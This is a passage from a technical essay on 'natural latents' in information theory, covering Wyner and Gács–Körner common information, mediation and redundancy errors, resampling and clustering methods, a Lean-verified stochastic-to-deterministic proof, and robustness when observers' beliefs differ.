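The three quantities, in bits, for several pairs of observables are:

| Observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit with private noise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with one misreading in a million | 0 | 0.99998 | 0.999999 |
| Two bundles of nine noisy copies of S | 0 | 0.991 | At most 0.99996 |
| A bit and a report that goes missing half the time | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
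| Two single noisy copies of S | 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

*Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) proves that both kinds of common information stay the same if sufficient statistics replace the observables. The private noise can therefore be ignored, and each bundle can be replaced by the number of ones in it.

If one reading in a million is wrong, the Gács–Körner measure falls from 1 bit to 0. Wyner's measure barely changes, and Wang and colleagues prove that it always varies continuously with the distribution. The gap between Wyner's measure and the mutual information is therefore a better test of whether an approximate natural latent exists. For the bundles, the gap is at most 0.009 bits, so once someone has seen one bundle, the other adds almost no information about S. For the single copies, the gap is 0.42 bits, and no exact mediator gives a smaller one.

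Wyner calculated his measure for the single copies exactly. With h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, it is

C_W = 1 + h(0.18) − 2h(0.1) = 1 + 0.680 − 0.938 = 0.742

which is exactly the information S carries about the copies. Such exact values are rare. According to *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019), explicit formulas are known for only a few kinds of distribution.

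If a concept is the variable that explains a correlation with the least information, S is a strong candidate, because no mediator carries less than 0.74 bits about the copies. But S carries 0.42 bits more than the copies share, and some other mediators don't contain S. If a concept has to be recoverable from either copy without error, there is no concept here, because the Gács–Körner common information is zero. Someone who only wants to predict X2 from X1 can't compute S, so she would do better with a bottleneck summary, such as the one that keeps 0.53 bits about X1 and gives 0.20 of the available 0.32 bits about X2.

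Yu and Tan describe a family of measures, due to Yu and two other colleagues, that connects Wyner's measure to Gács and Körner's. It uses the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. Each measure is the least information a variable must carry so that, once the variable is known, the maximal correlation is no higher than some limit. If the limit is zero, X1 and X2 must be independent given the variable, and the result is Wyner's measure. As the limit approaches 1, the variable has to account only for features that match perfectly, and the result approaches the Gács–Körner measure. The noisy copies have a maximal correlation of 0.64, so a limit of 0.64 or more requires no information, and the full 0.74 bits are necessary only if the limit is zero.

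Continuous quantities behave differently from hidden bits. If X1 and X2 are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the formulas in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* are

C_W = ½ log2((1 + |ρ|)/(1 − |ρ|)) and I(X1;X2) = ½ log2(1/(1 − ρ²))

The gap between them is log2(1 + |ρ|), which grows towards 1 bit as the observables agree more closely. Two equally precise measurements of the same length show why. Averaging them reduces the typical error by a factor of √2, so someone who has either measurement gains half a bit about the length from the other, no matter how precise the measurements are.

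Temperature has the same problem. Two chunks of gas, each one cubic millimetre, give estimates that agree to within a few parts in a billion, but each estimate still adds about half a bit of information to the other. If an observer is initially uncertain about the temperature by around 10%, the two chunks share about 24 bits, and the total error is about 1 bit. Larger chunks make this error smaller relative to the information they share, but don't remove it.

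## How can such a variable be found in data?

Checking a proposed latent variable is much easier than discovering one. To check whether temperature is the natural latent of two chunks of gas, an observer only has to estimate its mediation error and its two redundancy errors. Without a candidate, she has to search all the variables she could add to her model.

### Checking a proposed variable

A proposed latent comes with a rule P(Λ | X), which gives the probability of each value of Λ for each possible set of observations. The observer applies the rule to every data point, draws a value of Λ, and counts how often each combination of values occurs. From these counts she estimates the redundancy errors H(Λ | Xi) and the mediation error, which for n observables is

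Σ H(Xi | Λ) − H(X1, …, Xn | Λ)

This quantity is the total correlation given Λ. For two observables it equals the conditional mutual information.

Small samples tend to make the mediation error look too large, because chance patterns resemble dependence. If the observer checks the hidden bit S against N pairs of noisy copies, her estimate will average about 1.4/N bits when the true error is zero. With 100 pairs that is 0.014 bits, but the overestimate grows with the number of possible values. Two bundles of nine copies have 512 possible values each, so most of the 262,144 cells in their joint table will be empty in any realistic sample. If she replaces each bundle with its number of ones, which has ten possible values, the table will have 100 cells.

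Grouping the observables into a few blocks also tightens the error bounds, which, as Wentworth and Lorell point out, get worse as the number of observables grows. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to have any bias, and let Λ be whether it favours heads. Any 999 of 1,000 tosses leave about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about Λ. The bound for weak redundancy adds up one such error for each toss, giving about 41 bits, though Λ has only 1 bit of entropy. If the tosses are split into two blocks of 500, each block leaves about 0.06 bits of uncertainty, so the bound is about 0.12 bits.

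The drawback of grouping is that Λ only has to explain the dependence between blocks. If one block contains all the oaks and the other all the pines, Λ leaves out whatever only the oaks have in common.

### Redrawing every variable once

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell published a way to construct a latent without a candidate. It has three steps:

1. For each observable Xi, work out its distribution given the actual values of all the others.
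2. Draw a new value Xi' from that distribution, independently of the other draws.
3. Take the whole set of new values, X' = (X1', …, Xn'), as the latent.

In the example of the shared bit with private noise, X1 = (B, N1) and X2 = (B, N2). If X1 is 01 and X2 is 00, then given X2, X1 is equally likely to be 00 or 01, so the redrawn value X1' starts with 0 and ends with a fresh coin toss. The same is true of X2'. Redrawing always keeps B and replaces the noise, so B is all that X' reveals about the observables.

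With the noisy copies, the result is less tidy. If both copies are 1, each redrawn bit is 1 with probability 0.82, so both are 1 with probability 0.67. The errors, in bits, are:

| Latent | Mediation error | What the second copy adds about the latent once the first is known |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden bit S | 0 | 0.211 |
| The redrawn pair X' | 0.121 | 0.195 |

The last column is the redundancy error for stochastic natural latents. The deterministic version would not work here, because X' contains fresh random draws that no observable could determine.

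For X', the mediation error can never exceed this redundancy error. X1' comes from the distribution of X1 given X2, so the pair (X1', X2) has the same joint distribution as (X1, X2), and H(X2 | X1) = H(X2 | X1'). Therefore

I(X';X2 | X1) = H(X2 | X1') − H(X2 | X1, X')

X' includes X1', so H(X2 | X1') is at least H(X2 | X'), and

I(X';X2 | X1) ≥ H(X2 | X') − H(X2 | X1, X') = I(X1;X2 | X')

The right-hand side is the mediation error. An observer who finds X' nearly redundant therefore knows it is also nearly a mediator.

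Wentworth and Lorell call X' "competitively optimal", meaning that it is worse than the best natural latent by at most a limited factor. If some latent has a mediation error of ε_med and redundancy errors of at most ε_red, the redundancy error of X' is at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. The proof needs at least three observables and starts from the fact that if a natural latent exists, knowing X1 makes X2 and X3 nearly independent, because X1 already contains the latent's information. Wentworth and Lorell dislike the coefficients 9 and 7 and suspect that a proof for two observables would give smaller ones.

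One test of the construction used 24 measurements of a quantity θ. Both θ and the measurement errors were normally distributed, and the typical error was half as large as the typical variation in θ. X', computed from the distribution of the measurements alone, had a mediation error of 0.001 bits, compared with zero for θ, and a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, compared with 2.139 for θ. The theorem then rules out any latent for which 9ε_med + 7ε_red is below 2.13 bits, so an exact mediator must have a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits.

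Those 2.139 bits, or ½ log2(97/5), are the difference between knowing one measurement and knowing all 24. With two blocks of 12, the error for θ would fall to ½ log2(97/49), or 0.49 bits.

X' is a poor summary, since it has as many components as the data and consists largely of new noise. Sampling it also requires the conditional distribution of every observable given the rest, which is usually the hard part. X' is useful for proofs. Wentworth thinks it is mainly useful for ruling out better latents, for example when someone designs an artificial environment and wants to be sure what natural latents it has.

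### Fitting clusters

Latent class models, like Lazarsfeld's for questionnaires, start by assuming that a mediator with a few values exists. Fitting one means finding out which class each data point belongs to and what each class is like, and each answer depends on the other. The usual method, expectation–maximisation (EM), begins with a guess and alternates between the two. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the steps for naive Bayes:

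1. For each data point x, use the current estimates to calculate the probability that it belongs to each class y, which is proportional to q(y) × q1(x1 | y) × … × qn(xn | y).
2. Set the class size q(y) to the average of these probabilities. Set qj(v | y) to the fraction of class y for which observable j has the value v, with each data point counted in proportion to its probability of belonging to y.

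Suppose the data are a large number of triples, each made up of three noisy copies of its own hidden bit. EM starts with two classes of equal size and a guess that a copy is 1 with probability 0.6 in the first class and 0.4 in the second. Under this guess, a triple of three ones belongs to the first class with probability 0.6³/(0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.77. Once every triple has been divided between the classes according to such probabilities, the second step raises the 0.6 to 0.71. Further rounds give 0.84, 0.89 and 0.90, the true value. If the starting guess is 0.5 for both classes, every triple fits both equally well and the guess never changes. Two copies of each bit wouldn't be enough, because many different hidden bits give exactly the same joint probabilities for two copies.

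In the comments on *Natural Latents The Concepts*, a reader objected that this kind of definition is circular, because nobody can collect the set of all dogs without already having the concept "dog". The respondent compared the definition to two equations with two unknowns. One equation gives cluster membership in terms of the cluster parameters, and the other gives the parameters in terms of membership. As long as the equations aren't equivalent, they usually have only a few solutions. The reader's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that people who compare animals by fur and bark seem to know already what matters about dogs. The respondent conceded that choosing features is a separate problem, and hoped that many different choices lead to the same clusters.

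EM enforces mediation inside the model, because the product in the first step treats the observables as independent within each class, but it doesn't enforce redundancy. In the example, it finds the hidden bit even though a single copy isn't enough to determine that bit reliably. Finding a natural latent therefore requires fitting the classes first and then checking the redundancy errors.

Wentworth and Lorell did this with real data in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*. They used a standard data set of about 150 irises, with four measurements of each flower. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions twice, from different starting points, and treated the two runs as Alice and Bob. Each run's cluster label had about 1.57 bits of entropy, close to the 1.58 bits of three equal groups. They then calculated how many bits of uncertainty about the label appear when one measurement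 is missing:

| Run | Without the first | Without the second | Without the third | Without the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| Bob | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.177 |

These are errors for weak redundancy, and they are small. Knowing one agent's label left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so the two runs grouped most of the flowers the same way.

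The theorem doesn't fully cover this case, because it assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions, and the two runs made somewhat different predictions about new flowers. Wentworth and Lorell don't yet know how to allow for such differences, and their first attempt failed. Mediation is also doubtful for real flowers, because the fitted model treats the four measurements as independent within a cluster, but among irises of one species, longer petals tend to be wider. Alice and Bob also had the same algorithm, flowers and measurements, so I expect them to agree more than two different minds would.

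### Maximising shared information

Daniel C, in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, proposes a single quantity to maximise in place of the two conditions:

I(X1;Λ) + … + I(Xn;Λ)

A limit on H(Λ) stops Λ from copying the data. A bit shared by three trees adds three bits to this sum, a bit shared by two adds two, and a bit that belongs to only one tree adds one. When the limit is tight, the most widely shared information therefore goes into Λ first.

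If Λ is a function of the observables, both errors depend on the sum in a simple way:

total redundancy error = n H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

mediation error = Σ H(Xi) − H(X) + H(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ)

Here X stands for all the observables together. For a fixed H(Λ), everything on the right except the sum is constant, so the variable with the largest sum has the smallest errors of both kinds. Daniel C expects this to be easier to compute than the two conditions separately. However, the method does not limit the redundancy error of each observable, so the total can be good even when one observable reveals almost nothing about Λ.

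The user still has to choose the entropy H(Λ). In the range from the entropy of the largest redund to that of the smallest mediator, raising H(Λ) reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy error. For the shared bit with private noise, both limits are 1 bit, so there is no tradeoff. For two single noisy copies, the range is from zero to at least 0.74 bits.

In the example of the noisy copies, X1 has 1 bit of information about itself and 0.32 bits about X2, for a total of 1.32, while S has 0.53 bits about each, for a total of 1.06. With a limit of 1 bit, the method would therefore select one of the raw readings over the hidden bit that explains them both.

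Daniel C also reduces the search for a minimal latent to a search for the mediator with the least entropy. This helps because nobody can check directly that every other mediator determines a proposed latent. Suppose that a minimal latent Y exists, and let Z be a mediator with the least entropy. Z determines Y, so H(Z | Y) = H(Z) − H(Y). This difference can't be positive, because Z has the least entropy, so Y also determines Z and the two are equivalent. If no minimal latent exists, the search still returns a mediator, but other observers' mediators need not determine it.

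Total correlation explanation (CorEx), an earlier method by Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan, maximises the amount of total correlation that Λ removes. This equals

Σ I(Xi;Λ) − I(X;Λ)

and the method limits the number of values Λ can take. Subtracting the last term means that information private to one observable scores nothing. CorEx rewards mediation and leaves redundancy unchecked. Every exact mediator gets the maximum score, so for the noisy copies S, X1 and the three-valued W all score 0.32 bits. Limiting Λ to two values excludes W but can't decide between S and X1.

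Other methods first work out which observables belong together. Tetrad's *Latent Clusters*, a chapter in the manual of a program for causal analysis, describes algorithms that group observables by the patterns in their covariances, without estimating the hidden variables or fixing the number of groups in advance. For example, suppose that one hidden variable with a variance of 1 affects four observables linearly, with strengths a1 to a4, and that their noise is independent. The covariance of Xi and Xj is then ai × aj, so

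cov(X1,X2) × cov(X3,X4) = cov(X1,X3) × cov(X2,X4)

A single hidden variable of this kind can be a mediator only if the two products match. Even then, each observable may be too noisy to reveal the variable.

### Trials on larger systems

In 2021, before he had the natural latent conditions, Wentworth looked for compact summaries in a simulated world of 50,000 variables. He explains in *Computing Natural Abstractions* that the exact calculation is #P-hard in general, so it probably has no efficient general solution. Matrix algebra is enough, however, when the variables are normally distributed and linearly related. He scattered the variables over a plane and made each one a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise.

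He then picked neighbourhoods of roughly 110 variables that were far apart, and calculated how many weighted totals from one he would need to predict another. He needed at most seven for the first pair, and probably about three. For a second pair, which shared a neighbourhood with the first, he needed at most eight, and again probably three. The two most important totals for the shared neighbourhood were almost the same for both pairs, with correlations of about 0.996. As he enlarged a neighbourhood, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the number of totals needed stayed flat, so the totals weren't just a list of the boundary variables.

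The results depended on the layout. When Wentworth connected the variables at random, so that no two were many steps apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 totals and matched only some of the time. He had also tuned the strength of the connections to the boundary between two extremes, which he chose as the hardest case. Weaker connections would let noise erase all information over long distances, and stronger ones would make the whole system move together.

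This simulation supports the claim that a small summary captures the information distant parts of a system carry about each other, at least in a world with local, linear interactions. It is weaker evidence about natural latents, because Wentworth calculated what one neighbourhood reveals about another but didn't measure either error.

He later tried a similar calculation on networks that generate images, measuring how small changes in a network's internal inputs affect different patches of a picture. Patches that weren't adjacent depended strongly on the same few directions of change, and were otherwise roughly independent. The ways a given image could vary were also similar in two networks trained on the same data. He described this as rough heuristic testing.

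*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) addresses a related problem. It presents a method to recover a simplified causal model from low-level measurements, without an expert to propose one. The tests were also small in scale, using synthetic data and a small network that had learned a divisibility task. In the network, one recovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept the researchers thought the network might use. Two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32 on a related measure, while the control concepts scored at most 0.14. The researchers found these results hard to interpret, since a low score might mean that the network solves the problem in some other way. Their theory requires knowing the true number of hidden factors.

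None of these trials estimates both errors for a concept in a large data set or a large network. One reader of Wentworth's work suggested training a network to output Λ, with penalties for mediation error and for size. Redundancy would still have to be checked afterwards. When another reader asked how to find natural latents in a language model such as Llama, Wentworth said he expected researchers to choose an internal signal by any method they liked and then test it against the conditions. He said it was a big open question whether they should test it on samples or by analysing the model's structure.

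## How much error can the account tolerate?

Everyday concepts meet the natural latent conditions only approximately, so the theorems matter only if small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusions. Wentworth and Lorell's Theorem 1 meets this requirement, because the uncertainty that any mediator leaves about any redund is at most the sum of the errors. But some ordinary examples have an error that more data can't remove. The theorem also assumes that two observers make exactly the same predictions, which real observers never do.

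### The last half bit

In the example of Carol's coin, let each of her two batches, X1 and X2, now have n flips. The bias Λ is an exact mediator, so any error is in the redundancy condition. For a stochastic natural latent, that error is I(Λ;X2 | X1), the information the second batch adds about the bias once the first is known.

Only the number of heads in each batch matters. Since every bias is equally likely, every number of heads from 0 to n is equally likely too, so the number of heads has log2(n + 1) bits of entropy. For someone who knows the bias, it follows roughly a bell curve with variance nΛ(1 − Λ), which has an entropy of ½ log2(2πe nΛ(1 − Λ)) bits. Averaging this over all biases and subtracting it from log2(n + 1) gives

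I(Λ;X1) ≈ ½ log2(ne/2π)

Two batches are equivalent to one batch of 2n flips. Replacing n with 2n adds exactly half a bit to this formula, so the second batch adds about half a bit, however long the batches are. The rest of what a batch reveals about the bias is what the two batches share:

I(X1;X2) ≈ ½ log2(ne/4π)

The figures below come from calculations with the exact entropies, except for the last row, which uses the approximate formulas. Wentworth and Lorell don't give these figures.

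| Flips per batch | Bits the second batch adds about the bias | Bits the batches share | Added bits as a share of shared bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.49 | 2.25 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 3.88 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 5.54 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 8.86 | 6% |

The half bit arises for the same reason as it does with two measurements of a length. More flips determine more binary digits of the bias, but the next digit is always uncertain, and the second batch gives some information about it. The error therefore stays at about half a bit and shrinks only as a fraction of the information the batches share. That fraction falls so slowly that getting it below 1% would take about 6 × 10^30 flips per batch. With a hidden bit, the error itself falls towards zero as the batches grow.

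### Rounding the bias

The deterministic version of redundancy is stricter because a batch has to determine Λ almost completely. No finite batch can determine all the digits of a real number, so H(Λ | X1) is infinite and Theorem 1 gives no guarantee about the exact bias. One remedy is to round the bias by dividing the possible values into equal ranges and letting Λ be the range that contains the bias. The next table, also calculated directly, gives the approximate errors in bits for batches of 1,000 flips.

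| Number of ranges | Redundancy error for each batch | Mediation error | Total of the three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.94 | 3.02 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 1.59 |
| 13 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 4.7 |

Narrower ranges leave less unexplained, but it is harder to tell from one batch which range is the right one, as when Carol sorted her batches into ten ranges. The best compromise is about 13 ranges, with a total error of 1.5 bits. Longer batches allow narrower ranges, but the lowest total error stays at about 1.5 bits.

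Part of the guarantee still holds after rounding. If Alice uses ten ranges, her range has 3.32 bits of entropy, and by Theorem 1 any exact mediator that Bob uses leaves him at most 0.63 bits of uncertainty about her range. The tradeoff is that her concept leaves almost a bit of dependence unexplained.

### From stochastic to deterministic

The unrounded bias has a total error of 1.0 bits by the stochastic definition, and the best rounding has 1.5 bits by the deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured more generally that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with only slightly larger errors. The exact case is easy to prove, because an exact stochastic natural latent is the label of a block in the table plus irrelevant noise.

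A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", illustrated the conjecture with a bathroom. The temperature affects whether your mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. If you know the temperature, neither observation helps you predict the other. If you've seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin, but you still don't know what it is. The deterministic counterpart would be whether the temperature is one that fogs the mirror. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if the mirror fogs at nearly the same temperatures that cause goose pimples.

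The conjecture matters because each definition has a practical advantage. Stochastic natural latents are relatively easy to look for in data, since one can search for three measured variables, each of which makes the other two nearly independent. Deterministic latents give cleaner guarantees about translation between observers. Wentworth and Lorell complained that an ugly caveat applied to everything in their earlier paper on stochastic latents.

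In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. If the stochastic errors were at most ε, they wanted deterministic errors of about 2ε or 3ε. The bound also had to hold for large errors as well as small ones. In August they announced that they had found a proof themselves, with a factor of about nine. In the bathroom example, it has three steps:

1. Replace the temperature with a new value drawn from the distribution of temperatures given the state of the mirror. The mirror then carries everything that either observation reveals about the new value.
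2. Improve this latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge all the values that give the same probability of a foggy mirror. What remains is a function of the mirror's state.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty but decided to study the proof instead. After about 20 hours, they found a flaw in the first step, which is a version of the resampling procedure. Wentworth and Lorell had assumed that redrawing the latent could increase its errors only by a limited factor. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened their counterexamples to show that the factor has no limit. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the step, and added a notice to the post that the proof was invalid.

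A small example has the same defect. An alarm sounds with probability two in a million. There is a fire half the time it sounds, and never a fire without the alarm. X1 is the alarm, X2 is the fire, and Λ is also the fire. The only error is that the alarm leaves some uncertainty about the fire, which averages 2 millionths of a bit. Suppose we redraw Λ using only the alarm. The new value is "fire" in half of all alarms, whether or not anything is burning. If we know there is no fire, the alarm has only a one-in-a-million chance of sounding, so a new value of "fire" gives us about 20 bits by revealing that it did. On average, once we know whether there is a fire, the alarm now adds 10.2 millionths of a bit about the latent, five times the original error. If the probabilities were around 2^−100 instead, the new error would be 25 times the original. This example does not refute the conjecture,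 because the original Λ was already an excellent deterministic latent.

In October 2025 Lorell proved that the resampling step does work with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M, it is

JS(P‖Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

This measure never exceeds 1 bit, so a rare case can't contribute a penalty of 20 bits. Its square root also obeys the triangle inequality, so a proof can add up the changes from several steps. Lorell showed that redrawing the latent from one observable removes one redundancy error and leaves each of the other errors at no more than five times the sum of the original three. He wasn't sure the new measure was the right one. Theorem 1 and most related results use KL divergence, so this proof didn't settle the conjecture they needed.

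### Evidence from small cases

Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, returned to the original measure. They searched numerically for the best stochastic and the best deterministic latent for many joint distributions, and compared the sums of their errors. With two-valued observables, the deterministic sum was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. With three-valued observables, the worst reliable cases were around 1.79. Larger probability tables were hard to search because the optimiser often stopped at a suboptimal solution. They also had a nearly complete proof for two-valued observables that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

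Part of the reason the ratio stays low is that two crude deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X1;X2). A copy of X1 is an exact mediator, and its only error is H(X1 | X2). The total error of the best deterministic latent is therefore at most

min[I(X1;X2), H(X1 | X2), H(X2 | X1)]

For the two noisy copies of S, the total stochastic error is 0.32 bits for the constant, 0.42 for S and 0.68 for a copy. By this score, the constant is the best of the three, although using it amounts to having no concept.

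Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that no stochastic latent could be much better than this minimum. A reader ruled that out with an example of two strings of 2k random bits, whose first halves match and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but all three quantities in the minimum equal k bits. A general proof therefore needed a way to find the shared part of the data, and couldn't rely on constants and copies.

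### A proof that nobody has explained

Harwood and Gillen guessed in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two. It took seven months. In August, Lorell's *Redux* (2026) announced a proof that he had produced with language models over about a month. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each logical step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a function Γ of the observables such that, for every latent Λ,

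I(X1;X2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X1) + H(Γ | X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2 | Λ) + I(Λ;X2 | X1) + I(Λ;X1 | X2)]

The left-hand side is the sum of the deterministic errors of Γ, and the brackets contain the sum of the stochastic errors of Λ. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Contributors lowered this to 698 and then, by late August, to 96. A reader posted a lower bound of 1.948, which rules out the value of about 1.84 that Lorell's experiments had suggested.

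There is good reason to trust the result. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, so the main risk is that the formal statement isn't the one people meant. One reader, who had seen AI systems slip in extra assumptions, had written his own formal version of the conjecture by hand before the announcement. With a little connecting code, Lorell's files proved that version too.

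Lorell calls the proof "not suitable for even impolite human company" and does not explain it in prose. A comment on the version with C = 698 mentions two of the proof's tools, the maximal correlation between functions of the two observables and Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product. Lorell expects a proof with a constant close to the true value to be more informative, since a loose bound can come from steps that have little to do with the structure of the problem. He would also like a proof that constructs Γ.

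The size of C also limits how useful the theorem is in practice. For two bundles of nine noisy copies, the stochastic errors of S add up to at most 0.009 bits. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.86 bits, only slightly less than the 0.99 bits of a constant latent. With C = 2, the guarantee would be 0.018 bits. For Carol's coin, where the stochastic total is 1 bit, even C = 4 would be useless, because a constant latent already does better. The theorem shows that the deterministic error goes to zero as the stochastic error does, but a researcher with real data would still have to find a deterministic latent and measure its errors.

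Another limit is that the theorem bounds only the sum of the errors. One reader wanted a deterministic latent whose mediation error is no larger than the original's and whose redundancy error is at most a fixed multiple of the original's. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote a counterexample showing that this is impossible. For the noisy copies, suppose Λ reveals X1 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 99% of the 0.32 bits the copies share, and its redundancy error is 0.0068 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of the full 0.32 bits, which is slightly too large. Any other function of the copies has a redundancy error of at least 0.68 bits, a hundred times that of Λ. Lowering the probability of revealing X1 makes this ratio arbitrarily large, so no fixed multiple works. The guarantee becomes possible if the mediation error may rise by any fixed amount,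 however small.

A reader has also posted a Lean proof for more than two observables. It covers both weak and strong redundancy, and its bound depends on the number of observables.

### Two agents who disagree by 50 bits

All these results concern a single joint distribution. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) examines the case where Alice and Bob make slightly different predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had hoped to prove that if the KL divergence between the two distributions is small, then natural latents over them contain nearly the same information, but they found a counterexample.

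Someone sends X1, a random message of a million bits, through a channel, and X2 is the million bits that come out. If the channel works, X2 equals X1. If it is broken, X2 is random and independent of X1. Alice gives a probability of 2^−50, about one in 10^15, that the channel is broken, and Bob gives the same probability that it works.

The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, because that is how much evidence it takes to overcome odds of 2^50 to 1. Alice can use X1 as her latent. It is an exact mediator, and X2 leaves 2^−50 × 1,000,000 bits of uncertainty about it, or about a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, which is trivially redundant and has a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are therefore natural to within about a billionth of a bit, even though Alice's contains a million bits about the data and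 Bob's contains none.

The problem gets worse in larger versions of the example. With a message of n bits and a probability of 2^−m, the errors are about n × 2^−m, the divergence is about m, and the latents differ by n bits. If n = 2^(m/2), the errors shrink as m grows, while the gap between the latents grows exponentially. No general bound that depends only on the KL divergence and the naturality errors can rule this out.

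However, 50 bits is small only compared with two million bits of data. Alice expects the output to match the message and Bob expects it not to, so they disagree about nearly everything that connects X1 with X2. They would resolve the disagreement quickly. If the first 100 bits of output matched the message, Bob would give odds of 2^50 to 1 that the channel works.

Several commenters thought the result was desirable. One compared it to having two theories of how the brain works, where a short paper reporting a decisive experiment might contain very few bits and still change which concepts neuroscientists use. He also suggested that realistic agents would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis, along with the probability that the hypothesis is true. Another expected sudden changes like those at a phase transition, but hoped they would be rare. A third worried about translation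 between people and AI systems, because similar experience had seemed a reason to expect similar concepts. The reply was that people and AI systems might be close by some measure other than KL divergence, perhaps one that compares which actions are best according to their models.

The suggestion about separate hypotheses works well here. Let Λ* be the message if the output matches it, and blank otherwise. For both Alice and Bob, Λ* is almost exactly a mediator, and knowing either end of the channel leaves only about 5 × 10^−14 bits of uncertainty about it. Λ* is therefore a better natural latent than the ones they started with. They agree completely about what each of its values implies and disagree only about how often it will be blank. Bob finds his constant just as good because he expects that he will almost never need the message.

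Wentworth and Lorell reached a similar conclusion with latents from their resampling procedure. In the example, those latents still differ by about a million bits of information, but what a given value implies about the data differs by only about 100 bits on average. In July 2024 they extended this to any pair of distributions. The bound includes a factor equal to the number of observables, which they call "mediocre" and expect to improve. They also suggested using a different measure of closeness, or assuming one true distribution and requiring both agents to look for latents that are natural over it.

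### Latents that survive a change of weights

In August 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem about latents that stay natural as an observer's beliefs change. It came from a question about the word "red". A marker's redness may be natural over the parts of the marker, and a car's redness over the parts of the car, but what makes them the same redness?

The theorem starts with several distributions over the same observables and mixes them with weights α1, α2 and so on, which add up to 1:

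P(X) = α1 P1(X) + α2 P2(X) + …

The same rule P(Λ | X) defines the latent for every component of the mixture. If Λ is natural over the mixture and remains so when the weights change, then it is natural over each component. One reader gives the example of a trading firm that averages several models of share prices. If "market factors" are a natural latent of the average, and still are after the firm changes the weights, then each model must incorporate market factors. If one of the models output random prices, market factors would not remain a natural latent as the weights changed.

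If "remains natural" means that the errors stay below ε for every choice of weights, the proof is immediate, because one can put all the weight on a single component. The more interesting version requires only that small changes in the weights leave the errors unchanged to first order. Redundancy errors in the mixture are at least the weighted average of those in the components. Since errors can't be negative, a component with weight αk has an error of at most

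εk ≤ ε / αk

Wentworth and Lorell show that mediation errors obey this inequality when the weights have no first-order effect on the errors, but the inequality doesn't hold for mediation errors in general.

In the channel example, Bob's constant fails the condition because its mediation error rises by 10,000 bits for each percentage point he adds to the probability that the channel works. Λ* does much better, with redundancy errors of at most 1 bit whatever the weights. That bit comes from the uncertainty about whether the channel works, so the errors are nearly zero if the channel certainly works or is certainly broken.

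The theorem therefore gives Alice and Bob a reason to prefer Λ*, but it doesn't show that they would both find it. It takes a single latent as given and doesn't establish that a robust one exists for other data. Its second version is also weak for unlikely hypotheses. If a hypothesis has a weight of 2^−50, an error of a billionth of a bit in the mixture allows an error of a million bits in that component.

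In a 2025 discussion, Wentworth acknowledged that the agreement condition still lacked this kind of robustness. He thought the Solomonoff version partly avoided the problem, since it needs no shared probabilities. A reader doubted that this helped much, because both agents in that version still have to observe exactly the same data.

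## How does the account handle many overlapping concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell's conditions apply to one latent variable at a time, but people have thousands of overlapping concepts. An oak is also a tree, a plant and perhaps part of a particular wood. Oaks have more in common with each other than the general facts about trees. A variable that made all trees independent would therefore have to include the facts about oaks, the facts about pines and whatever the trees on one hillside share, which is more than people mean by "tree".

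Suppose trees 1 and 2 are oaks and trees 3 and 4 are pines. All four trees share a bit T, the oaks also share a bit O, the pines share a bit P, and each tree has one bit of its own. All seven bits are independent and fair. An observer can read T off any tree, but given T, the oaks still share one bit and the pines another, so T has a mediation error of 2 bits. The triple (T, O, P) is an exact mediator, but an oak gives no information about P. The four trees therefore have no exact natural latent.

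Wentworth answers that different latents are natural over different parts of the world. Here (T, O) is an exact natural latent for the two oaks, (T, P) is one for the two pines, and T is one for any pair of an oak and a pine. In his own example, what all cats have in common is spread over every cat, while one cat's genome is spread over that cat's cells.

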